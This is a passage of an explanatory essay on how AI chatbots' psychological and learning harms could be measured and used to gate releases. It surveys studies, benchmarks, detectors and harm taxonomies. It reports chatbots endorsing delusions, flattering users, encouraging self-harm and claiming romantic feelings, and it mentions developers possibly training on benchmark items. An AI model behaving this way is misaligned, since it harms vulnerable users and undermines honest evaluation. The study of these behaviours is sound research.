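A safety framework could do what these experiments did and test what people can do once the chatbot is taken away. A company might randomly assign volunteers to the old model, the new model or no AI, then test them unaided on the same day and again some weeks later. It could also count how often they gave up. To test judgement, it could plant errors in the AI's answers and count how many people caught them.

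A company that trains frontier models could easily afford such a trial. It would need about 900 people, split into two groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss as large as the one in Turkey. Detecting a difference of a twentieth of a standard deviation between two models would take about 12,500 people. Paying each of them $50, as Contractor and Reyes paid students for attending both sessions, would cost roughly $600,000. However, the entrance-exam losses in China took two years to appear in full, so a test before release could not replace monitoring afterwards.

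The company would still have to decide how large a loss is unacceptable, and for which skills. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Generative AI Use by Students Causes Significant Decline in Academic Performance* (2026), already treats the Chinese exam results as harm from AI, but its text is AI-generated and doesn't represent the OECD's official view.

A company would also need to test the whole product, because switching to a new model may affect learning less than changing the model's instructions. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, another meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning outcomes between versions of ChatGPT. Bastani and colleagues' two chatbots used the same model but different instructions, and only the plain one lowered exam scores.

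## Whether psychological harm can be measured well enough to hold back a model

If a student relies on a chatbot, an exam taken without it will show roughly what she has lost. There is no similar exam to measure harm to a man who suspects his neighbours. Suppose a chatbot tells him, "That must be frightening." A good therapist might say the same thing. The reply becomes harmful only if he hears similar ones every night for a month and takes them as agreement. Another user, upset about a noisy street, might hear them just as often and sleep better. A tester who sees only the reply therefore can't tell whether it is harmful.

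OpenAI's framework tracks only risks that the company can measure, so the difficulty of measuring psychological harm could keep it off the list even if everyone agreed that it was serious enough to include. Researchers have tried to measure it by simulating users, replaying real conversations, scanning live ones and running trials with people.

### Simulated users

In the simplest test, testers send a model one message from a person in distress and grade the reply. This is cheap, easy to repeat and good at catching crude failures, such as a chatbot ignoring an explicit mention of suicide. It can't show how a chatbot behaves after an hour of conversation. Testers can study that by having another model play the user, as OpenAI now does.

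*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Medicine*) used this method on nine chatbots. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or permission for something risky. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each of the 30 resulting users in three conversations with every chatbot, 810 in all. Its instructions were to steer the chatbot towards a failure without openly asking for anything forbidden. It stopped after ten exchanges, or earlier if it judged that the chatbot had failed. Claude models then scored how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 to 10.

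The chatbots did worst with users who had psychosis or mania, and their behaviour grew more concerning as conversations went on. Newer models generally did better than older ones, except for xAI's Grok. When the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue, the chatbot's later replies were less concerning for at least five exchanges, by about 0.4 points on average. So one bad reply makes the next somewhat more likely, which a test of separate replies can't detect.

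Ten exchanges is still a very short conversation. A reviewer pointed out in the *Peer Review File* (2026) that some users in recent tragedies had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on the risk, but results from a simulated user that is trying to provoke failures could just as easily overstate it.

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) starts from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot seemed to have contributed to serious harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 turned each case into 120 scenarios by varying the user's age, sex, income and circumstances. It also wrote the user's messages, in which the person gets steadily worse in the way clinicians describe for that condition. The researchers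 fed the messages from all 2,160 scenarios to four models, which produced 157,054 exchanges. GPT-5-mini then judged whether each reply made the situation better, worse or neither.

Apart from the introductory exchanges, 53% of the replies improved the situation and 37% made it worse. GPT-5 averaged 87% helpful replies, while Euryale, a model that hobbyists adapted for role-play, averaged 26%. The models did best on depression and suicide, and worst on homicide and addiction. They also handled early signs of trouble worse than an open crisis. Even GPT-5 helped only 76% of the time at the first stage, compared with 93% at the fourth.

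Poor handling of early signs would be an important weakness, since slow harms give few other signs, but the method may exaggerate it. GPT-5-mini, the judge, didn't see the earlier conversation but was given a scenario description that included the expected ending. In one scenario, a young girl calls the chatbot her secret best friend. A judge that has read that she will become unable to stop using it may mark down a friendly reply that most parents would find harmless. The script was also fixed, so the simulated girl got worse however well the chatbot answered her.

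### Replaying real conversations

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) reused chat logs from the earlier study of delusional spirals instead of inventing users. They picked 589 stretches of conversation, averaging about 19 messages each, from 18 of that study's participants. In each stretch, the original chatbot had shown a behaviour they wanted to study. They gave each new model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages, and a language model scored the reply for 16 behaviours. They did not add the new reply to the conversation, so every model received the same history.

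| Replies showing the behaviour | Original conversations | GPT-4o, tested again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional content, such as endorsing a delusion | 86% | 50% | 16% |
| Sycophancy | 62% | 36% | about 21% |
| Relationship claims, such as romantic affection | 67% | 36% | 11% |
| Helping with or encouraging harm | 12% | 7% | under 1% |

GPT-5.4 did far better than the chatbots in the original conversations. It also discouraged self-harm or violence in 63% of the relevant replies, compared with 25% originally. Other recent models did much worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced delusional content in 64% of replies, and one version of Grok 4.20 did so in 70%. Larger models were not reliably safer than smaller ones from the same company.

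The middle column is puzzling, because most of the original conversations were with GPT-4o. One explanation is that the researchers picked moments when the chatbot behaved badly, and a second attempt at the same moment will often turn out better by chance. Another is that the original users were talking to the ChatGPT app, which has hidden instructions and may remember earlier conversations. The researchers tested the bare model through its API, the interface that programmers use, so their results may underestimate how often the app behaves this way.

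In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5, some through the API and some in the chat interface, and found that the models behaved very differently in the two settings. When they tested the same API model again two months later, its behaviour had reversed. A company that relied on such a test would have to repeat it regularly, even between releases.

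Test results also depend on conversation length. When Moore and colleagues added another 350 earlier messages to the start of a conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30% to 41%. Tests that begin with a fresh conversation probably make chatbots look safer than they are. But long conversations don't make every model worse. 404 Media describes a study from the City University of New York and King's College London in which a simulated user showed signs of delusion to five models, and the safer models became more cautious as the chat went on.

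Scores from replaying a conversation can't show how often a model would get into one like it by itself, because a safer model might have calmed the user at the start and never reached the point where the test begins.

### Scanning live conversations

No test before release can anticipate everything a billion people will type, so companies also run automated detectors on real conversations. But a detector can't observe whether someone's life is getting worse. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, therefore counts chatbot behaviors that could plausibly lead to harm instead of trying to detect harm itself.

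They chose eight such behaviours. In four, the chatbot claims to have consciousness, emotions, a body or a human past. In the other four, it asks the user to stay for its own sake, presents itself as a substitute for human company, promises to agree no matter what, or helps the user invade someone's privacy.

The researchers tried to provoke these behaviours in several commercial models and collected 47,062 replies. Language models then checked each reply for all eight behaviours, which produced about 374,000 labels, only 2.7% of them positive. The researchers used these labels to train detectors. In the best one, which the paper calls a cascade, a low-compute statistical filter picks out suspicious replies and a language model then checks only those.

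On replies that a person had labelled, 86% of the cascade's flags were correct (precision) and it found 76% of the real instances (recall), averaged over the eight behaviours. On a sample of ordinary conversations, the filter reduced the number of language model checks by 97%. Few companies would pay to scan every reply without a saving like that.

One annotator supplied all 2,959 human labels behind these figures, so a "right" flag is one that this person agreed with, and nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed. The researchers also chose the labelled replies so that the behaviours were fairly common among them, and precision usually falls when a behaviour is rarer. In conversations from the companion app Replika, the cascade's estimated precision was 76%.

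The researchers can't say how common the behaviours are in ordinary use, or how many instances the cascade misses there. (They report that it flagged 1.5% of ordinary replies, but this may be a slip. The cascade can flag only what the language model confirms, and the language model on its own flagged 0.4%.)

Akpinar and colleagues warn that a flag isn't evidence of harm to any user, and they leave it to future research to find out whether people who get many flagged replies fare worse. In the DelusionEval conversations, they found that a chatbot that had just shown one of the flagged behaviours was between 3.6 and 7.3 times as likely as usual to show it again in its next reply. Repeated flags may therefore be a better warning sign than single ones.

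The list also has a large gap, because it includes agreement only when the chatbot promises to agree unconditionally. A chatbot could calmly agree with the man about his neighbours every night and the detector would find nothing, though it might raise a flag if the chatbot helped him spy on them.

### False alarms

Detection errors can distort OpenAI's estimates of distress, and they also matter for individual users, because most of a detector's flags may be wrong. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 1,500 in every million. Suppose a detector finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,200 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly, so about one flag in nine would be right.

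Whether that is acceptable depends on the response to a flag. Showing a crisis line to eight people who don't need it does little damage, but sending the police to their homes would do a lot. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.12%. If a second check were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, about nine in ten of the people flagged by both would be in trouble. But the two checks together would miss 36% of the people in trouble, up from 20%.

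A company deciding whether to release a model can compare totals, so it doesn't need each flag to be right. The table shows what might happen if it tried a new model on a million users.

| Per million users | Old model | New model, twice as many people in trouble | New model, slightly more false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in trouble | 1,500 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Correct flags | 1,200 | 2,400 | 1,200 |
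| Wrong flags | 9,985 | 9,970 | 11,183 |
| All flags | 11,185 | 12,370 | 12,383 |
| Share of flags that are right | 11% | 19% | 10% |

If the number of people in trouble doubled, the total number of flags would rise by only 11%. With this many users, chance would not explain that rise. But the total would rise just as much if the number of people in trouble stayed the same and the false-alarm rate went from 1% to 1.12%, and a warmer writing style alone might cause that change in the false-alarm rate.

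The company could tell the two apart by having people read a random sample of the flagged conversations. About 260 from each model would usually be enough to distinguish 11% from 19%, if the readers judged them correctly. This would take a few days' work, and staff would have to read some very private conversations.

### Trials with people

A trial can measure how a chatbot affects people, whereas researchers using the other methods can only guess. But the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues was much too small to find rare harms, and a company might have replaced the model before such a trial ended. OpenAI, for example, released new models in August, September and October 2026. Researchers also can't ethically assign someone with psychosis to the chatbot they suspect is more harmful.

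Trials may be more useful for checking cheaper tests, such as benchmarks. The University of Oxford (2026) describes a study in which real people used chatbots for medical advice, and the chatbots' benchmark scores were a poor guide to how well people did with them. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, thinks developers should test such systems with diverse, real users, much as drug companies run clinical trials. The study didn't cover delusions or dependence, but there is little reason to expect benchmarks to predict those any better.

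### Public benchmarks

A company that writes its own test can make it easy without meaning to. Public benchmarks let outsiders run the same test on every company's models.

One of the best-known benchmarks is Spiral-Bench, by the researcher Sam Paech. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, it has 30 simulated conversations of 20 turns, in which the model Kimi-K2 plays a trusting "seeker" who is easily drawn into conspiracy theories and wild ideas. The Decoder also reported that when the benchmark launched in 2025, GPT-5 and o3 scored above 86 points, while a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4. Those models are now old, but a gap that wide suggests that companies can do a lot about the problem.

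*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) is narrower and more clinical, since it covers only suicide risk. The May 2026 version has 100 simulated users, designed with help from clinicians. Ten of them are at no risk, so a chatbot can also lose points for raising the alarm needlessly. Each user has two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot. A language model then grades each conversation by answering up to 35 short questions, most of them yes or no. The questions cover whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the person to human help, was supportive, and was honest about the limits of an AI. Testing one model costs about $220, so a company could easily afford to test every update.

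Belli and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. They gave each model a grid of 20 numbers instead of an overall score, because an average could hide a serious failure on one of the five questions. Spring Health, which employs most of the researchers, has been less cautious in its marketing. In *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI*, Mathew, its chief product officer, advertises that the company's own chatbot scored 82 out of 100, higher than general-purpose chatbots.

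A company couldn't use either benchmark as a general test of psychological safety. A model might respond well to suicidal users and still wrongly tell a user that he has discovered a new law of physics.

### Whether the scores mean anything

Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. For a test of psychological harm, the scores must reflect how the chatbot behaves with real users, and that behaviour must harm them psychologically. The evidence for the first condition is mixed, given the differences between the app and the API. There is hardly any direct evidence for the second, because none of these studies has linked a model's score to what later happened to the people who used it.

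Researchers usually rely on clinicians' opinions, but clinicians often disagree. When Weilnhammer and colleagues had 27 clinicians rate how concerning the chatbots' replies were, agreement between any two was low (an intraclass correlation of 0.31, where 1 is perfect). The automated judge agreed with a clinician slightly more than two clinicians agreed with each other. The researchers take this as support for the judge. It suggests that the judge is no worse than one more clinician, but it doesn't show that the judge or the clinicians are right.

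Random disagreement is easy to reduce by asking more people. If one clinician's rating has a reliability of 0.31, the average of ten would have a reliability of about 0.82. But some of the disagreement is probably about what good care is, and averaging would hide that. One of the journal's reviewers pointed out in the *Peer Review File* that good therapy for psychosis relies on validating a patient's feelings, and that therapists don't always challenge the patient's beliefs. The same reviewer noted that an ordinary friend would usually reassure someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder, even though repeated reassurance can keep the illness going, and asked whether people should expect a chatbot to do better than a friend.

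Clinicians agree much more when the question is narrower. Using VERA-MH's rules for suicide risk, trained clinicians reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. The two figures use different statistics, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large and suggests that a gate for suicide risk would be better justified than one for "concerning" behaviour in general. However, a narrow test leaves out most of what worries people about chatbots, including the slow harm that the man suffers.

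A test can also lose its validity once companies try to do well on it. Mathew reports that Spring Health's chatbot first scored 76 on VERA-MH, then 82 after the company improved how it supports people between detecting a risk and handing them over to a clinician, a weakness the test had revealed. The higher score may reflect a real improvement, which is what a good test should lead to, but it would have risen in the same way if the company had only learned which responses the judge scores highly.

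Belli and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Their benchmark generates new conversations every time, which makes it hard to memorise, but the 100 simulated users are public and a developer could train on them. Developers would be under much more pressure to do so if a test result could block a release. An outside body could keep some of the simulated users secret and change them regularly. It could also check whether a model that improved on VERA-MH also improved on a test its developer had never seen.

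### The tests that already delay releases

Tests for biological and cyber danger have serious weaknesses too, but OpenAI still lets them delay a model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, looked at experiments on how much AI models help people do harm. They found samples that were too small, missing control groups and methods too inconsistent to compare. Researchers also can't ask volunteers to make a real pathogen, so they use safer tasks and assume that success at those predicts success at the dangerous one. Biosecurity experts disagree considerably about how much danger AI adds.

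In one respect, psychological harm is easier to measure than biological risk. Nobody knows how a score of 31% on OpenAI's virology test relates to the chance of an outbreak, or can check without one. Some chatbot users are already coming to harm, so researchers could compare models' scores on tests for psychological harm with hospital records or trial results, and discard the tests that don't predict harm.

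In other respects, psychological harm is harder to measure than cyberattack capability. A cyberattack on a test network either works or fails, and one success shows that the model can carry one out. Flattery is a tendency, so testers have to estimate how often the model flatters real people and then decide what rate is too high.

Mistakes also have different consequences in the two kinds of test. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, and that experiments should be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect that matters. OpenAI's caution over Astra followed similar reasoning, but no chatbot could pass such a strict rule for psychological harm.

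A fixed pass mark would also have problems. In the 810 conversations, Weilnhammer and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 1.02 for concerning behaviour, close to the best possible. When GPT-5 played the users and did the judging, the same model scored 1.9. A company with a limit of 1.5 would have released the model or held it back depending on which test it ran.

Comparisons seem to be more reliable. When two judges from different companies scored the same conversations, their overall ratings correlated at 0.91, so they largely agreed about which conversations were worse. Luke Nicholls, who led the study of five models that 404 Media described, also favors basing a standard on comparisons. He told Futurism that "if it's achievable in some models, the standard should be achievable industry-wide". His study used only one invented user, so it is weak support for an industry-wide rule,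 but the other tests also found large gaps between models.

A company could start by comparing each model with its predecessor, using the same simulated users and the same judge. If the new model did clearly worse, the company would hold it back until clinicians had read a sample of the bad replies and decided whether they were dangerous. OpenAI had everything it needed to do this when GPT-5.6 Sol scored worse on self-harm than the model before it.

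## Which categories of harm have been proposed

A company can compare a new model with the old one only on harms it has thought to test for. Researchers have proposed many lists of harms, and the lists differ partly because the researchers used different methods. Some collected risks from other people's papers, while others asked users what had gone wrong or worked from a theory of emotion.

### Where the main lists come from

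Many later lists build on *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), by Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind. The paper, published a few months before ChatGPT was released, describes 21 risks in six areas, from hate speech to environmental damage. One area, human-computer interaction, covers harm that arises because people talk to the system much as they would to a person. This includes users trusting a human-seeming system too much or telling it their secrets. The taxonomy has no category for delusions or withdrawal from friends.

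Researchers at MIT adapted that scheme for a public database of AI risks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, explain that they searched for existing classifications, asked experts for more, and recorded each risk as its source presented it. When a risk didn't fit the scheme, they changed the scheme. The database now has more than 1,700 risks from 74 classifications, in seven domains and 24 subdomains, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*

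The latest published breakdown dates from 2025, when the database had 65 sources. Of these, 49% mentioned a harm of human-computer interaction, 75% mentioned failures of AI systems themselves, and 76% mentioned socioeconomic and environmental harm. MIT CSAIL reported that 41% of the sources in the first version, from 2024, mentioned harms of human-computer interaction. If the coding stayed the same, about two thirds of the sources added between the two versions must have mentioned these harms, so interest seems to be growing. But they made up only 7% of the individual risks, which suggests that many sources mention them only briefly.

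A database compiled from existing classifications will miss any harm that they all miss. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) describes the nine classifications added in December 2025. One is about public chatbots and others cover robots, AI scientists and catastrophic risks, but none is mainly about mental health.

*From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2024) bases its categories on users' accounts. The researchers surveyed 283 adults with lived experience of mental illness, nearly all recruited in the United States, who said a chatbot had affected them badly. From 290 usable accounts, they identified 19 chatbot behaviours, 21 psychological effects and 15 contexts, which they checked in workshops with seven members of a mental health advisory board. In about half of the accounts, the effect interfered with the person's daily life.

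Some of the harms in these accounts are easy to overlook. One person asked a chatbot for ways to reduce anxiety, and its unexplained refusal made the anxiety worse. Another mentioned hearing noises at home. The chatbot suggested that past schizophrenia might be the cause, and the person began to distrust their own senses. This second case is nearly the opposite of what happened to the man who suspected his neighbours, and training a chatbot to challenge every odd belief might cause more cases like it.

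The survey recruited only people who already thought a chatbot had harmed them, though, so it would have missed the man.

Ifländer and colleagues avoid that problem by counting an effect as harmful whether or not the person recognises it. Their June 2026 taxonomy of affective harms, meaning harms that arise because people have emotions, comes from theory and existing research. It has three types:

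- self-alienation, in which someone's emotional reactions gradually come to reflect the system's influence more than her own history and values;
- unfairness, for example when a system regularly misreads the emotions of one social group;
- relational harm, in which attachment to a system displaces human relationships or makes them harder to sustain.

Self-alienation is the most original of these categories and the hardest to use. The person's changed reactions still feel like her own, so she can't report the harm. An observer would also struggle to tell it apart from an ordinary change in feelings, such as losing interest in an old friend.

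The newest list is a research agenda. The AI Psychological Research Coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026), a press release, followed an October meeting of psychologists and civil society leaders in North Carolina. They agreed on seven areas that urgently need research, which SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) lists:

- mental illness, including acute risks, crises and deaths;
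- cognitive functioning, including learning;
- social functioning, including attachment and relationships;
- processes within the person, such as identity and the regulation of emotion;
- overreliance and dependency, including use that resembles addiction;
- epistemology and information, or how people come to know things;
- human development, especially in children and adolescents.

These areas resemble the topics in a psychology textbook. They are useful for dividing work among researchers, but a company would have to decide what counts as damage to "social functioning" before it could test whether a model causes any.

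### What each list includes

In the table, "partly" means the harm appears only inside a broader category or in a limited form. Some of these judgments are inferences from short definitions.

| Harm | Weidinger (2022) | MIT database | Survey of users | Affective harms | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | Partly, as too much trust in a human-seeming system | Yes, under overreliance | Yes, including attachment and preferring AI to people | Yes, as one-sided attachment | Yes, an area of its own |
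| Delusion | No | Partly, under false information | Partly, as reinforced false beliefs | Partly, under clinical harms | Partly, under mental illness |
| Self-harm | Partly, as bad advice | Partly, under toxic content | Partly, under bodily harm | Partly, as an acute outcome | Partly, under mental illness |
| Manipulation | Yes | Yes, mostly by people misusing AI | Yes, a group of chatbot behaviours | Partly, through emotional priming | Not named |
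| Loss of skill | No | Partly, as "cognitively enfeebled" users | Partly, as weaker critical thinking | Only skills needed for relationships | Yes, under cognitive functioning |
| Loss of autonomy | Partly, through manipulation | Yes, a subdomain of its own | Yes, as loss of agency | Yes, for emotional life | Not named |
| Damaged relationships | No | Partly, as weaker social ties | Yes, as friction and withdrawal | Yes, including harm to other people | Yes, under social functioning |
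| Harm to child development | No | No | No, adults only | No | Yes, an area of its own |
| Discrimination | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in how systems treat emotions | Not named |

None of the five lists has a separate category for delusions, although OpenAI has tested for them since 2025. A company that took its tests directly from the research literature might therefore miss one of the most serious harms on record. The broader categories are a poor substitute because they don't separate minor errors from serious harms. For example, the MIT database's entry for false information would cover both a chatbot that gets a date wrong and one that confirms a man's belief in a conspiracy against him.

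Only the coalition lists harm to child development. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist who helped convene its conference, surveyed more than 2,000 middle school pupils in one American state. SmarterArticles reports that roughly two to four pupils in every classroom would rather interact with an AI than with another child. This finding is a good reason to study the subject, but it doesn't show that chatbots have harmed these children, some of whom may already have been lonely.

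The coalition probably left out discrimination because it wants to direct money towards neglected psychological questions, and discrimination is already widely covered. Four of the five lists include it, and 63% of sources in the MIT database cover unfair discrimination, more than any other kind of harm. Even so, a company that used the seven areas as a complete checklist would miss a chatbot that treats distressed users differently because of their race or religion.

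### Behaviour, effect and context

Harms can be categorized by what the chatbot does, what happens to the person, or the person's situation. Chandra and colleagues keep all three separate because the connections between them vary. They illustrate this with short stories, each combining several people's accounts. In one, a chatbot gives a harmful suggestion to John, who is restless but coping, and he simply trusts it less afterwards. In another, a chatbot makes the same kind of mistake with Leah, who is struggling with her body image, and her physical health suffers.

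Different chatbot behaviors can also cause similar harm. A chatbot refuses to help Jane, who has a history of addiction and depression, and she feels that it doesn't see her as an individual. Raj, who has a history of schizophrenia, feels much the same after a chatbot persuades him to doubt his own sense of reality. A test for refusals would detect Jane's problem but not Raj's.

Behaviour is the easiest of the three for a company to test and change. But a list of behaviours can stop reflecting the harm that justified it, so that a model improves on every item while its users do no better. Effects matter most, but they often appear too late to stop a release. A company therefore needs to name the effect it wants to prevent, choose behaviours that plausibly cause it, and use the contexts to decide which users to simulate, including both Leah and John.

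*MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests models as counsellors, classifies harmful conversations by whether the AI or the user starts them, because the same reply can mean different things in each case. If a user says his neighbours are spying on him, the chatbot needs to avoid reinforcing that belief. A chatbot that suggested the spying first would have a different fault, and a company would need a different test to find it.

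### Who suffers the harm, and how fast

Ifländer and colleagues also sort harms by whether they affect the user, a social group, other people in the user's life, or society. They argue that harms at the broader levels are more than the sum of harms to individuals. Suppose a chatbot misreads messages from one ethnic group as angry more often than messages from other groups. Each misreading may be trivial, so a tester looking at single conversations would find little wrong and would see the unfairness only by comparing the groups.

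Harm to third parties deserves more attention than it gets in most of these lists. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattering advice made people less willing to repair a quarrel, and the other person in the quarrel never used the chatbot. Such harm also weakens the objection that protecting users is paternalistic, because a woman who chooses an AI companion that always takes her side may also affect her sister, who had no say in the choice. This harm is hard to measure in practice because the company will probably never hear from the sister.

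Harms also differ in how long they take to develop. Ifländer and colleagues distinguish harm from a single reply, from a series of exchanges, and from long use that changes how someone feels and judges. Most safety tests cover only the first well. Among the accounts that Chandra and colleagues collected, effects lasted a few days in 34%, a few weeks in 28%, and up to a year or more in 8%. These figures describe how long people felt the effects, not how long the chatbot took to cause them, so a lasting harm could still come from one bad reply.

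Some proposed harms don't come from a model's replies. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), whose list comes from social media commentary, includes anxiety about rapid technological change and grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. That grief complicates deciding whether to release a new model, because replacing a harmful model could itself hurt the people most attached to it. A company could reduce that harm by giving users notice, but its safety framework would have to cover the model it is retiring as well as the one it is launching.

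### One pattern counted in two ways

Suppose a woman talks to a companion app every evening. She turns to it first whenever she is upset, asks it how to answer her sister's messages, and says she finds it easier to talk to than her friends. Whether the company counts her in its harm statistics depends on which categories of harm it measures.

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, listed behaviours separately from harms. The first list has 14 behaviours that may be signs of emotional overreliance, which they define as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. The woman's behaviour would probably fit that list, since she manages her feelings through the app and defers to it about her sister. The second list covers bad consequences for the person, for a particular relationship or for their wider social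 life. Her case would fit that list only if she mentioned such a consequence, for example that she and her sister had stopped speaking.

The researchers applied both lists to 114 conversations that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated, excluding conversations that were only role-play. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 72 conversations (63.2%), but visible harm appeared in only 12 (10.5%). The number of worrying conversations a company reports could therefore depend on whether it counts the behaviours or visible harm.

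Neither figure is a good estimate of how many people the apps harmed. Many of the behaviours may be harmless, and the sample was a small group of volunteers. The count of harms could also be too low. Among the donors whose files had usable dates, half of the chat histories covered about two and a half hours or less, which leaves little time for slow harms to appear. People also don't tell a chatbot everything that goes wrong in their lives.

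A limit based on the first list would probably raise many false alarms, while one based on the second would mean waiting until people had been hurt. Nguyen and colleagues suggest responding in steps as the behaviours recur and combine. That seems right for helping individual users. A company could also use the same data to compare models by counting how often the behaviours build up instead of how often they occur once.

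Under Akpinar and colleagues' list of eight chatbot behaviours, the woman would count only if the app did something on the list, such as asking her to stay for the app's sake. That list is better for finding a fault in the product, while Nguyen and colleagues' first list is better for finding a person who may need help.

### Whether long lists dilute attention

People who want short safety frameworks worry that every new category takes attention from the others. The lists of harms proposed in research partly support this concern. Chandra and colleagues' behaviours, effects and contexts could combine in 5,985 ways, and no company could set a threshold for each combination. Some of their effects, such as regretting having used the technology, are also too mild to justify holding back a model.

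Long lists of harms can leave psychological harm under-represented. Chandra and colleagues argue that earlier taxonomies did this by treating it as a subcategory of broader risks. An MIT survey of experts shows that a harm can also be overlooked when it is listed. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged how severe each of the database's 24 types of risk could become by 2030. One type was overreliance, whose definition includes emotional dependence.

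But the severity scale, which MIT FutureTech published in full, had columns for ten kinds of harm, including injury, financial loss and damage to privacy, and none for psychological harm. If a million people became dependent on chatbots and lost their friends, but nobody was injured, an expert would have had no obvious column for it. The experts ranked dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power and false information highest, but because the scale lacked a column for psychological harm, their ranking is weak evidence that emotional dependence matters less.

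The objection is persuasive for release gates, since a company can manage only a few, but much less so for monitoring. Monitoring a harm takes fewer resources, and without it a company can't get the evidence it needs to justify a gate. The EU's Code of Practice combines a short fixed list with a wider search for other risks. A developer could similarly monitor a long list of harms and use a short list for gates, as long as it had rules for moving harms between the two.

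### Tests for including a category

Akpinar and colleagues chose behaviours that could plausibly lead to psychological harm, were defined narrowly enough for people to identify reliably, and could be measured from a single reply. The first two criteria would suit a safety framework well, but the third would exclude nearly every harm that develops slowly, so a framework would need to accept evidence from whole conversations or from trials.

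People who disagree about how much these harms matter might still accept five conditions for a gate:

- There is evidence, beyond a plausible story, that something the product does contributes to lasting damage.
- Trained people who judge the same cases usually agree.
- Results differ between models or versions, so the company can do something about them.
- The category would catch a serious failure that the existing categories miss.
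- The company can say in advance what result would delay a release and what it would do next.

The conditions leave out severity because the two sides disagree about it. Someone who wants gates only for catastrophes could add a minimum number of deaths, and someone who cares more about individual users could set a much lower threshold. Both would know they were disagreeing about severity, and both would need a better reason to include or reject a category than how alarming or vague it sounds.

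Bad responses to suicidal users would probably meet all five criteria. Chat logs show chatbots encouraging self-harm, clinicians agree fairly well when they have clear rules, and models differ widely. Reinforcing delusions comes close if the test measures whether the chatbot endorsed a false belief, which is narrower than whether its reply was "concerning". Loss of skill has better experimental evidence than either, but the company would have to test the whole product, not just the model.

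Emotional reliance should not be a gate yet, because nobody has shown which patterns of use lead to harm and which provide harmless comfort. It belongs on the monitoring list. Harm to children's development belongs there too, since there is even less evidence about it. Self-alienation would not meet the second condition until someone finds a way to recognise it.

A company should also apply the conditions when it removes a category, and say which ones the category fails. OpenAI didn't say which ones persuasion failed. If it had said that the tests were unreliable, researchers could have tried to improve them, but better tests would have made no difference if its reason was that the harm wasn't severe enough.

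## Who decides which harms count

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, it accepted a chatbot that made far fewer factual errors than its predecessor but did worse on self-harm in tests with simulated users. In making that decision, OpenAI itself answered the empirical question of how many people would get dangerous replies and how much damage those replies would do. It also answered the value question of whether fewer errors could make up for that damage.

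Measuring a harm and deciding how much of it to accept require different kinds of authority. A psychiatrist can study whether a delusion lasts longer when a chatbot agrees with it, but her training doesn't qualify her to decide how many prolonged delusions a society should accept in return for a product that a billion people find useful.

### Companies and their advisers

Companies have a good practical claim to decide which harms count, because only they can see users' conversations and test a model before its release. They also make thousands of small choices about a chatbot's tone that no legislature could make for them. But they profit from the product while other people suffer the harm, so they are badly placed to judge how much harm is acceptable.

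OpenAI has tried to make up for this with outside advice. Its post *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a panel of researchers in fields such as psychology and child development to "advise us, pose questions and help define" healthy interactions with AI. A second post, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, says the council will help "define and measure well-being", which gives it some influence over what OpenAI counts. OpenAI consulted individual members about which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress.

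OpenAI chose the council's members. The council has no veto, and OpenAI says that the company remains responsible for its own decisions. One press article, *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*, criticised the lack of a suicide prevention expert, a surprising gap given that a family had sued the company over their son's suicide seven weeks earlier. OpenAI did have crisis intervention specialists in a separate network of physicians.

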